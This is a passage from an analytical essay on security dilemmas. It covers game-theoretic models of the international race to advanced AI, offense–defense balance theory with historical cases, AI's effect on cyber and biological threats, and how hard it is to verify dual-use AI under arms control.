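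The assumption that one defector ruins everything matters at least as much. If the group could absorb one defector without loss, the required reliability in the middle case would fall from 95.6 percent to about 87 percent. This is a strong reason to design a project that can survive some cheating.

### Four models of the AI race

Writers on AI have often used the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the case for racing rests on it, and they dispute the payoffs. In other work, the modeler builds the temptation to develop unsafely into the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment on how language models behave in an idealized race between companies, makes unsafe development the better choice in every single round, and only the winner risks a setback. Behavior in such a game is not evidence that the real race has those payoffs.

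*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, shows how payoffs determine which game two rival countries are playing. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the economic and military tasks that need human thought. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either imposes a shared loss c on both. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain, before subtracting c, of (0.5 − x) times the difference in value between finishing first and second. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination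 game, which has the structure of an assurance game.

If the first prize is 100, the second prize is 20 and x is 30 percent, the gain from speed is 0.2 × 80, or 16. In this model, the trust required for restraint is the gain from speed divided by the shared cost, c. When c is 10, the gain is larger than the cost, so both countries race. When c is 20, restraint is rational for a country that thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to show restraint. When c is 40, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

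Restraint also gets harder as the technology seems nearer. In a version of the model with many rounds, careful development can yield more in the rounds before the technology arrives, which offsets the temptation to race. With a shared loss of 10 and a 10 percent chance per round that the technology arrives, careful development has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 6 more.

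Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A race to build it could then provoke war, because rivals would see it as a threat to their existence. The winner might lose control of the system, and even a controlled system could end democracy at home by giving a few people enormous power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and that they face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

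Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. The trust required is then only about 11 percent, which fits their view that verification could be far from perfect. The figure is low largely because restraint alone is barely worse than mutual racing. If restraint alone were worth −20, the trust required would be 72 percent. In another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, and it considers the two disasters equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent confident in Chinese restraint, though adding the dangers of war and domestic tyranny would lower that figure.

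Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It models the moment when a party must either deploy a powerful system or let its rival go first. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the loss each party suffers in a global catastrophe, and I the investment. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a party deploys whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

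With a prize of 40, an 80 percent chance of safety, a catastrophe cost of 200 and an investment of 10, leading has an expected value of −18, while following has one of −40. A rational party therefore deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The algebra is right, but Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. In the RAND model too, once the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared loss whatever the first country does. If A and B both hold back, however, neither deploys and both get 0. With the same numbers, A should wait if it is more than 55 percent confident that B will too. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 200, the threshold falls to 11 percent. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier to justify while mutual restraint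 is still possible, but it doesn't deter a party that is sure its rival will go ahead.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and that a state that wins despite pausing never does. A state can therefore lower the risk by pausing even if its rival races. In their formulas, when the two states are evenly matched and technological uncertainty is low, the pausing state wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 percent.

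The result depends on the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe victory would be. If the winner takes everything, both states race when this ratio is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when the ratio is above about 8.9. Between those values, they are in an assurance game, and the trust required falls from 79 percent at a ratio of 2 to 48 percent at 3 and 20 percent at 5.

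Unequal states can reach a different outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both act alike, this happens at ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6. The researchers think governments are moving toward a moratorium because concern about AI is rising, but their evidence consists mostly of expert statements, American polls, and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024. It shows that people are worried but gives little indication of how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

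The four models differ mainly in how much the loser gets and whether one party's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Root (2026) gets a similar change in results within a single study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

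Tan also describes a trap that projects to secure civilization seem especially likely to fall into. Both parties can believe at the same time that their own system is safer than their rival's, and this belief makes leading more attractive by D, the harm from a catastrophe, times the believed difference in safety. If D is 200, a believed advantage of five percentage points is worth 10, enough to cover the whole investment in the example. The party would then deploy for any prize, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make it more eager to do so.

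### Lowering the trust required

A state can make restraint less risky for its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, even though this would make it harder for America to coerce the Soviets. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small ones. A party stands to lose less from any one act of cheating in a series of three-month pauses, each followed by an inspection, than in a single ten-year pause.

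Sharing the prize helps because it reduces the fear of coming second. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower a share of about 44 percent would remove the incentive to deploy too early. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, giving a safe loser 30 percent of the value of victory halves the ratio at which evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. But a winner with a decisive lead could break a promise to share and keep everything, which is the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Joint control of the computers from the start would probably be more credible than such a promise.

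## How to estimate whether attack or defense has the advantage

In the arming game between A and B, the trust required for restraint was one half when defense was easy and eight ninths when attack was easy. An assessor therefore needs some estimate of the offense–defense balance, which is how much attackers must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending.

Jervis thought the balance involved two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, the state is better off striking first or absorbing the rival's attack.

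Cost matters most for arms races. Suppose states A and B can each offset a dollar of the other's new forces by spending 50 cents. If A adds $20 million, B restores its safety with $10 million, A responds with $5 million, and so on, until the race ends after they have spent about $40 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.10 instead, each response costs more than the last, and the race stops only when one side runs out of money or gives up.

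Timing matters most in a crisis. In 1914 the generals on both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. The admirals saw no such advantage in moving first, because submarines, mines and coastal forts made it foolish to attack a fleet in its harbor. So the armies rushed to attack while their countries' navies prepared to defend.

Defense can be cheaper than attack even when striking first brings an advantage. Two countries may be able to defend their borders cheaply and still have reason to strike first if their bombers stand unprotected on runways. A cyber weapon often works only until the target repairs the flaw it exploits, so its owner may feel pressure to use it early even if it was expensive to build. Most later writers measure only cost, so an assessor who relies on them has to check separately whether either side has reason to strike early.

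### A narrow definition and a broad one

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose B has spent $100 million on defending a province and A would need $300 million of forces to take it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3 to 1. If A can afford only $250 million, B is safe. If cheap drones then let A take the province for $200 million, the ratio falls to 2 to 1 and A can invade, though neither country has become richer or more hostile. Whether A can invade depends on its budget as well as the ratio, so a rich enough state can conquer a poor one even where defense has a large advantage.

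The definition assumes that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, because otherwise the ratio would partly reflect their mistakes. That assumption is hard to apply to new weapons. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, use indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann's work to assess whether drones help Taiwan defend itself against China. They think drones can help by wearing down an invading force and making it harder to supply, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and changes how its forces fight.

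Stephen Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defines the offense–defense balance much more broadly, as roughly how easy conquest is given all the factors that affect it, including weapons, military doctrine, geography, the loyalty of the population and the behavior of allies and neutrals. One of his measures is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so when he calls a period offense dominant, he means only that attack is easier than usual.

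Considering factors besides weapons helps explain cases that weapons alone cannot. In the 1860s, some changes in weaponry favored attack and others favored defense, yet Prussia won three wars of expansion between 1864 and 1870. Van Evera attributes its opportunity to diplomacy, above all to Britain's withdrawal from continental affairs and Russia's loss of interest in preserving the balance among the western powers.

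Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Expansion is more rewarding, so it tempts even fairly benign governments. Governments also expand for safety, because their existing borders are hard to defend, and they resist each other's gains more fiercely, because a small gain can lead to a large one. A surprise attack gains more, and a state that expects to decline has more reason to fight early. Governments present their rivals with more faits accomplis, reach fewer agreements, keep more secrets and arm faster. Easy conquest also reinforces itself, because states that believe attack has the advantage buy offensive forces and find it harder to stay out of their allies' wars.

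He illustrates the effect on surprise attacks with force ratios. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state's 1-to-2 inferiority into a 2-to-1 superiority. That advantage means little if an attacker needs 3 to 1 to conquer, but it decides the war if the attacker needs only 1.5 to 1.

For a civilizational security project, the balance's effects on agreements and secrecy may matter most. When attack is easy, a small violation can do great harm, so governments insist on strict inspection but also hide more from inspectors. A shared monitoring body would probably be most useful under these conditions, but would also meet the most resistance.

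### The cult of the offensive

The best-known error about the balance is European governments' belief before the First World War that attack had the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most leaders expected the next one to be the same. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because reservists would need three or four weeks to arrive, and by then "the affair will already have been settled". In 1984 articles, Van Evera and Jack Snyder called this faith in attack the "cult of the offensive".

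World War I disproved the belief that attack had the advantage. Fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came. Van Evera explains that railways also let defenders bring up reserves faster than invaders could, because retreating armies destroyed the track and countries used different gauges. Jervis thought that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into each other's territory, and each could have done so without giving the other a reason to strike.

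Van Evera compares the actual offense–defense balance, the balance that leaders perceived, and the amount of fighting among the great powers across eight periods of European history.

| Period | Actual balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defense | Defense | Low |
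| 1856–1871 | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Low |

He concludes that war follows the perceived balance more closely than the actual one. The table fits that claim, but its two columns differ only for 1890–1918, so the comparison depends on a single war. He also estimated the ratings himself, knowing which periods had been violent.

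Some historians doubt that the single case, 1914, shows mistaken faith in attack leading to war. Keir Lieber argued in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway, more out of ambition. If he is right, 1914 is less an example of that mistake than of greed. Jervis noted that Grey and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared the harm the war would do, though he thought the prevailing view was that the winner would gain from it.

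After 1918 many governments made the opposite mistake. Britain and France expected trenches to decide the next war too, and three months into it the French prime minister described the western front as deadlocked. German armored forces broke through it the following spring. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, analysts at first concluded that $20,000 missiles had made $500,000 tanks obsolete, but closer study left Jervis unable to say whether the new weapons favored attack or defense.

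In each case, people used the most recent war to predict the next one. Anyone who judges the effect of AI from last year's models risks the same mistake.

### The case against the theory

Jack Levy reviewed the literature in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and found that writers used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. A period can favor attack in one sense and defense in another. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theoretical analysis.

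In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Lieber examined whether railways, the artillery and small arms of the First World War, tanks and nuclear weapons had the effects that offense–defense theory claims. He found that the evidence poorly fits the rule, often assumed by theorists, that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Railways, for example, made armies more mobile but, on Van Evera's account, helped the defenders in 1914. Lieber also found little evidence that beliefs about technology drove leaders' decisions to go to war.

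Stephen Biddle objects that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. In *Military Power* (2004), he points to the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through the British lines using much the same equipment as in the preceding years of deadlock. The attackers relied on short surprise bombardments and on small groups of infantry that moved from cover to cover. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British armored divisions with command of the air failed to break a deep German defense. An observer with a complete list of each side's equipment would have had trouble predicting either result.

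Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports the criticism that Van Evera's definition is too broad. If the "ease of conquest" covers weapons, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy, it is hard to measure, and the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy comes close to being true by definition. Lynn-Jones generally defends the theory, but he thinks scholars should study separate balances for the world, for a region or for a particular pair of states instead of looking for a single balance.

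In *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney tested statistically whether shifts in the balance predict wars and lesser armed disputes, and found little support for the idea. The theory may be wrong, or the measure of the balance may be poor, which is a serious possibility given Levy's complaint. Still, a strong and simple relationship between the balance and war should probably have shown up.

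The theory's logic also faces objections. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, points out that when conquest is easy, the loser of a war may lose everything, which should make cautious leaders less willing to start one. Van Evera accepts the reasoning but says that very few policymakers in history have argued this way. In a model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because deterring attack then takes few arms. As attack gets easier, they become worse off at first and then somewhat better off again. If this is right, a project that makes attack a little harder when it is very easy could leave states worse off.

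The claim that has held up worst is the broadest one, that the technology of each era sets an offense–defense balance that predicts how often states will fight. It still makes sense to ask a narrower question about a given attacker, target and objective: what resources would the attacker need to succeed, and what would the defender need to prevent it? Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, defends a version of this narrower approach, in which the feasibility of attack depends on the dominant military technology in its geographic setting.

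Perceptions of the balance also remain useful, perhaps more so for understanding the security dilemma. A government that believes attack is easy will arm and look for a chance to strike, whether or not it is right. Van Evera found that European elites regularly exaggerated the power of attack. The evidence that perceptions matter more than the actual balance in causing war is weak, for the reasons given above, but governments can only act on the balance they believe in. An assessor should therefore estimate both the actual balance and what the relevant governments think it is.

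### When both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defense often changes as budgets grow. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit unknown flaws in software. In both models, growing investment on both sides favors attack when spending is low and defense when it is high. A ratio such as 3 to 1 may therefore not hold at every level of spending. Even if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million may not overcome $2 million.

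An attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. While defenses are thin, there are many gaps, and more investment makes the attacker better at finding and using them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once the defender begins to cover everything, the attacker finds less and less to exploit by spending more. They call this defensive saturation. France's Maginot Line may be an example. It did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, so the defenders might well have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

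Suppose a program has N flaws, and that the attacker finds each one with probability a and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability d, all independently. The attacker can use a given flaw with probability a(1 − d), so the chance that it has at least one way in is 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ. If the two sides are equally good at searching, a and d both equal some p, and the attacker's chance is highest when p is one half, because p(1 − p) is largest there. With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

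| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

AI that helps both sides search equally well would therefore make the program less safe if it raised p from 10 to 50 percent, but safer if it raised p from 50 to 99 percent. An assessor who knows only that AI finds more flaws cannot tell whether it will favor attack or defense.

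Saturation is also harder to reach in large systems. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, each side would have to find about 99.99 percent of them before the chance that the attacker had a way in fell below 10 percent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the result assumes a fixed system with a finite number of flaws. Real systems change constantly, and each release can add flaws.

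Attackers and defenders may not improve at the same pace. Suppose an attacker with the newest AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten flaws, while a hospital with an old system has only a 50 percent chance of repairing each one. The attacker will then have a way in more than 99 percent of the time. Defense may do well in the long run, but the hospital could still be very vulnerable for a few years.

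Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conditions for this kind of scaling probably fail for missile defense but may hold for defense against drone swarms. They mention biological weapons in their opening questions, but their two formal models cover only invasions and software, so their result does not show that defense against biological weapons will eventually have the advantage.

### Cyber attack and defense

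Whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace depends heavily on how many attempts they can make before someone notices. The usual argument that they have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once, which is true, but defenders have advantages too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success among nine advantages of attackers, along with choosing their targets and timing. It also lists advantages of defenders, including that attackers must get through every layer of defense and that attacks take time. If an intruder must pass five layers and has an even chance at each, a single attempt has about a 3 percent chance of success, but 100 independent attempts have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

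In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2016) argues that cost alone is the wrong measure because governments also care about what an operation is worth. She defines the balance as the value of an attack minus its cost, compared with the value of the defense minus its cost, for a particular pair of opponents. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But both sides probably valued success so highly, at around a hundred times the cost, that the expense hardly mattered.

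Slayton also stresses organizational skill. Stealing data from a badly run network is easy, while producing a precise physical effect takes a capable team that understands the machinery, so attackers lose some of their advantage when they turn from information to physical infrastructure. This resembles Biddle's point about armies, and AI could reduce this disadvantage by supplying skills that an attacker lacks. A Belfer Center brief on Slayton's work adds that belief in the superiority of attack encourages governments to favor offensive operations, which raises tensions and often leaves their own systems more vulnerable.

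The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025) in September 2025. Withers thinks that AI had until then helped defenders more than attackers, mostly by letting them watch more systems and respond faster. He gives three reasons why this might not last.

His first argument concerns the price of running the best models. If it costs $1,000 to search one component of a network thoroughly and the network has 10,000 components, the defender pays $10 million to search them all, while an attacker who picks ten promising ones pays $10,000. The argument is weaker for widely used software, because its developer can search it once and send the fix to every user.

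Automation could also remove the limits that human labor places on attackers. Cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Withers attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated operation takes. AI that carried out every stage by itself could work fast enough to support an invasion. Finally, AI systems make mistakes, which harm defenders more than attackers. A hospital cannot let an unreliable system shut down its machines, but a criminal may not care much about collateral damage.

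Withers insists that the outcome is "not predetermined" and depends on the tools and on policy. His report uses examples to support an argument about mechanisms, but doesn't estimate the overall balance. It is also out of date where he describes the systems of 2025 as having only nascent abilities to carry out complex operations autonomously.

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. That makes it harder to treat AI as a minor aid to attackers. But the institute measured what models can do, not how much a well-run defender would have to spend to stop them. The ability to find flaws also helps defenders repair them. To estimate the balance, the institute would need to give defenders the same models, set a budget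 for each side and measure how often attacks succeeded.

Even that experiment would cover only one kind of contest. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes particular campaigns from the internet as a whole, where insecure technical standards and cheap, badly protected devices create openings that anyone can exploit. A ministry might keep out every intruder while crime remained widespread across the rest of the network.

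### Biological attack and defense

The best experimental evidence on AI and biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants were given tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet.

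Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

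The trial is reassuring about novices in the summer of 2025, but so few people finished that it could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The trial did not test experts, who may gain more from AI because they know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

A larger gap is that the trial includes no defense. Defenders in biology rely on vaccines, early detection and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and AI may speed up all of these. But biological defense can be much slower than cyber defense, because a developer can send a software fix around the world in a day, while a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed. AI could quite possibly help defenders in the laboratory and still help attackers more in the months before a vaccine reaches anyone.

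No one can combine these findings into a single offense–defense balance for AI, because the studies concern different attackers and targets and measure different things. Slayton compares values and costs in dollars, the UK institute scores models' performance, and Hong and colleagues count how many people finish a laboratory task. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies the factors involved but gives no single verdict. An assessor of AI should judge each important threat separately, name the attacker and the defender, and date the estimate, because one from 2025 may already be wrong.

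### When one success is enough

Most of the measures discussed so far suit contests in which the defender can survive some losses. A bank can lose 1 percent of its deposits to fraud every year and stay in business, and a country can give up a province and recover it later. But a project to secure civilization may have to prevent an event from ever happening.

The same weapons can favor attack or defense, depending on how low the defender needs the attack's chance of success to be. Suppose a $1 billion attack is sure to succeed if undefended, and every $100 million of defense halves its chance of success. Lowering that chance to 1 percent costs about $660 million, so defense is cheaper than attack. Lowering it to one in a million costs about $2 billion, which makes attack cheaper. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the assessor has to choose a threshold of success before the ratio of the two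 sides' costs is meaningful. The 1 percent standard would be too weak if such an attack came every year, because small yearly risks add up over a century. The risk is higher still if many groups can attempt the attack.

Defenders against extinction also cannot learn from failures the way a bank learns from each fraud, because nobody would survive to do so. Even a defense that has held for 80 years could, at 95 percent confidence, have an annual failure rate as high as 3.7 percent. Past success therefore cannot show that a defense is good enough, so its designers have to rely on testing its parts and reasoning about how those parts might fail together.

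A standard this strict makes it more tempting to police laboratories and data centers abroad, which requires an ability to intervene in other countries that a frightened government would itself call offensive. Measures that limit the damage of a successful attack are less intrusive. If stockpiled protective equipment and clean air in buildings keep an engineered disease to thousands of cases, one successful attack is no longer enough to destroy a civilization. Most of these measures give neighboring states little to fear, though a state that could withstand a pandemic might also be less afraid of starting one.

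## How to check whether defensive preparations look defensive

A government that stockpiles vaccine might be protecting its people, or it might be preparing to release a disease they are vaccinated against. Its neighbors have to judge which from what they can observe. Distinguishability is how well others can tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack.

Jervis thought that whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones mattered even more than the offense–defense balance. When defense is cheaper than attack but relies on the same weapons, a state's precautions still frighten its neighbors somewhat. But if the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack, it can make itself safer without making others less safe, and the security dilemma nearly disappears. States that only want security can then recognize one another by the weapons they buy, and they get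 a warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive ones. They can also agree to ban offensive weapons, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis described four possible worlds, based on whether offensive and defensive postures can be told apart and whether offense or defense has the advantage. A state's posture is the mix of forces it keeps and how it deploys them.

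| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell the postures apart | "Doubly dangerous": security seekers arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be safe at once |
| Others can tell the postures apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; states get some warning | "Doubly stable": states can be safe without frightening anyone |

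In the doubly dangerous world, forces that can attack are a security seeker's best protection, so it buys the same weapons as a greedy state and has the same reason to strike first in a crisis. Jervis knew of no case that fits completely, but he thought the situation in Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, came close.

If defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike, a state that wants only security can keep fewer arms than its rival and take its time responding. Low spending is therefore some evidence of a state's defensive aims, though high spending may only mean that it is afraid. Jervis thought most of history resembled this case. Fortifications made attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also support an invasion.

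When attack has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look different, a state that wants only security can buy defensive forces and watch for neighbors that buy offensive ones instead. This works only if attack's advantage is moderate. If defense costs too much, even such a state may buy offensive weapons or strike first.

In the doubly stable world, a security seeker can build defenses and largely ignore its neighbors' defenses. Jervis claimed that Europe would have been in this world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same article that, for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, nobody could have distinguished forces for holding territory from forces for taking it. Both claims can be true only if governments could have bought different forces, such as fixed guns and trenches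 instead of armies built to advance. An assessor should therefore consider the postures available to states as well as the ones they have.

### What weapons reveal

Disarmament negotiators between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. A committee of military experts proposed mobility as the test, since a gun that cannot move under its own power can only defend the territory around it. Forts count as defensive under this test, and so does Russia's use of a different railway gauge. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns, which can break through fortifications, were especially useful to an attacker. Jervis adds that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

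The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, but in 1973 Egypt used them to cover its attack on Israel. Defenses can also free their owner to attack someone else. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory, and would change their foreign policies. The forts would keep France from helping those countries against Germany.

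Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied to such objections that some cases were clearly offensive or defensive, even without a fine line between the two. Jervis agrees that aggressors may want forts, but points out that a state with forts, fixed guns and only a small army would not be much of a menace. A state's combination of forces is therefore more informative than any single weapon.

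Suppose state B again thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is greedy, and A builds forts. If a greedy A and a harmless A would each build forts 70 percent of the time, B's estimate stays at 20 percent. A then adds armored divisions, which a greedy A would do 80 percent of the time and a harmless A 20 percent of the time. B's estimate rises to 50 percent. If A had not added them, the estimate would have fallen to about 6 percent.

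The relative size of forces can also show whether preparations look defensive. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted Japan to accept 60 percent of America's strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70. A Japanese spokesman said that the extra margin would let America attack, and that America seemed to want that option because it insisted on the margin. His argument holds if, for example, an attacker needs a 3-to-2 advantage, since 10 to 6 is enough and 10 to 7 is not. American naval officers agreed that the 60 percent limit would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

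Inferring a state's intentions from its arms can go wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more arms when it was already too strong for anyone to attack. His suspicion was justified, but a state that feared attack might have bought the same arms.

### Technology with civilian uses

Jervis mainly compared weapons with one another, but much of what a civilizational security project would build also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask instead how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. This differs from telling offense from defense, since a fort is plainly military but mostly defensive, and a delivery drone looks civilian but could carry a bomb.

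Telling the military version of a technology from the civilian one depends on whether they look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, also matters. The more uses a technology has, the more an inspector learns about things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

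Vaynman and Andrew Coe had earlier described the underlying trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing the inspected state's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a factory makes no armed drones may also learn what it could produce in wartime and how to destroy it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence, as with warships |
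| Hard to tell | States need intrusive inspections but can accept them, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons |

Suppose a country has 20 data centers and may be hiding a banned military project in one of them. If they all look alike, inspectors have to enter 18 to have a 90 percent chance of finding it, and they learn the layout of 18 possible targets. If the project needed equipment that is visible from outside and only three of the buildings had it, inspectors could find the project or rule it out by visiting those three.

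Such visible differences can help countries agree on arms limits, as the history of rockets shows. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while larger space rockets still took off from pads above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe think the physical differences had an effect of their own.

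By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and civilian activities in space. Several rounds of talks failed to produce a ban.

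Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and rated 23 of the episodes as strong support for their theory. But they rated the technologies and the outcomes themselves, presumably knowing which technologies had led to treaties. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. They rate one of these, motor vehicles since 1885, as strong support even though they record no attempt to negotiate limits. States may never have wanted limits on motor vehicles.

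### What outsiders can see of AI

Outsiders can see a good deal of the equipment behind AI. The largest data centers are huge and use a lot of power, and chip sales and shipments leave records. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same data center could run a model that designs drugs and, hours later, one that plans cyberattacks. Outsiders also cannot inspect the algorithms, and a company may use its best model internally before anyone else knows it exists.

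Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Some people have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe think this would fail, because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other forces, while an inspection of an advanced AI model could reveal military and commercial secrets. They also suggest that a country could convert a civilian AI system to military use in hours instead of months.

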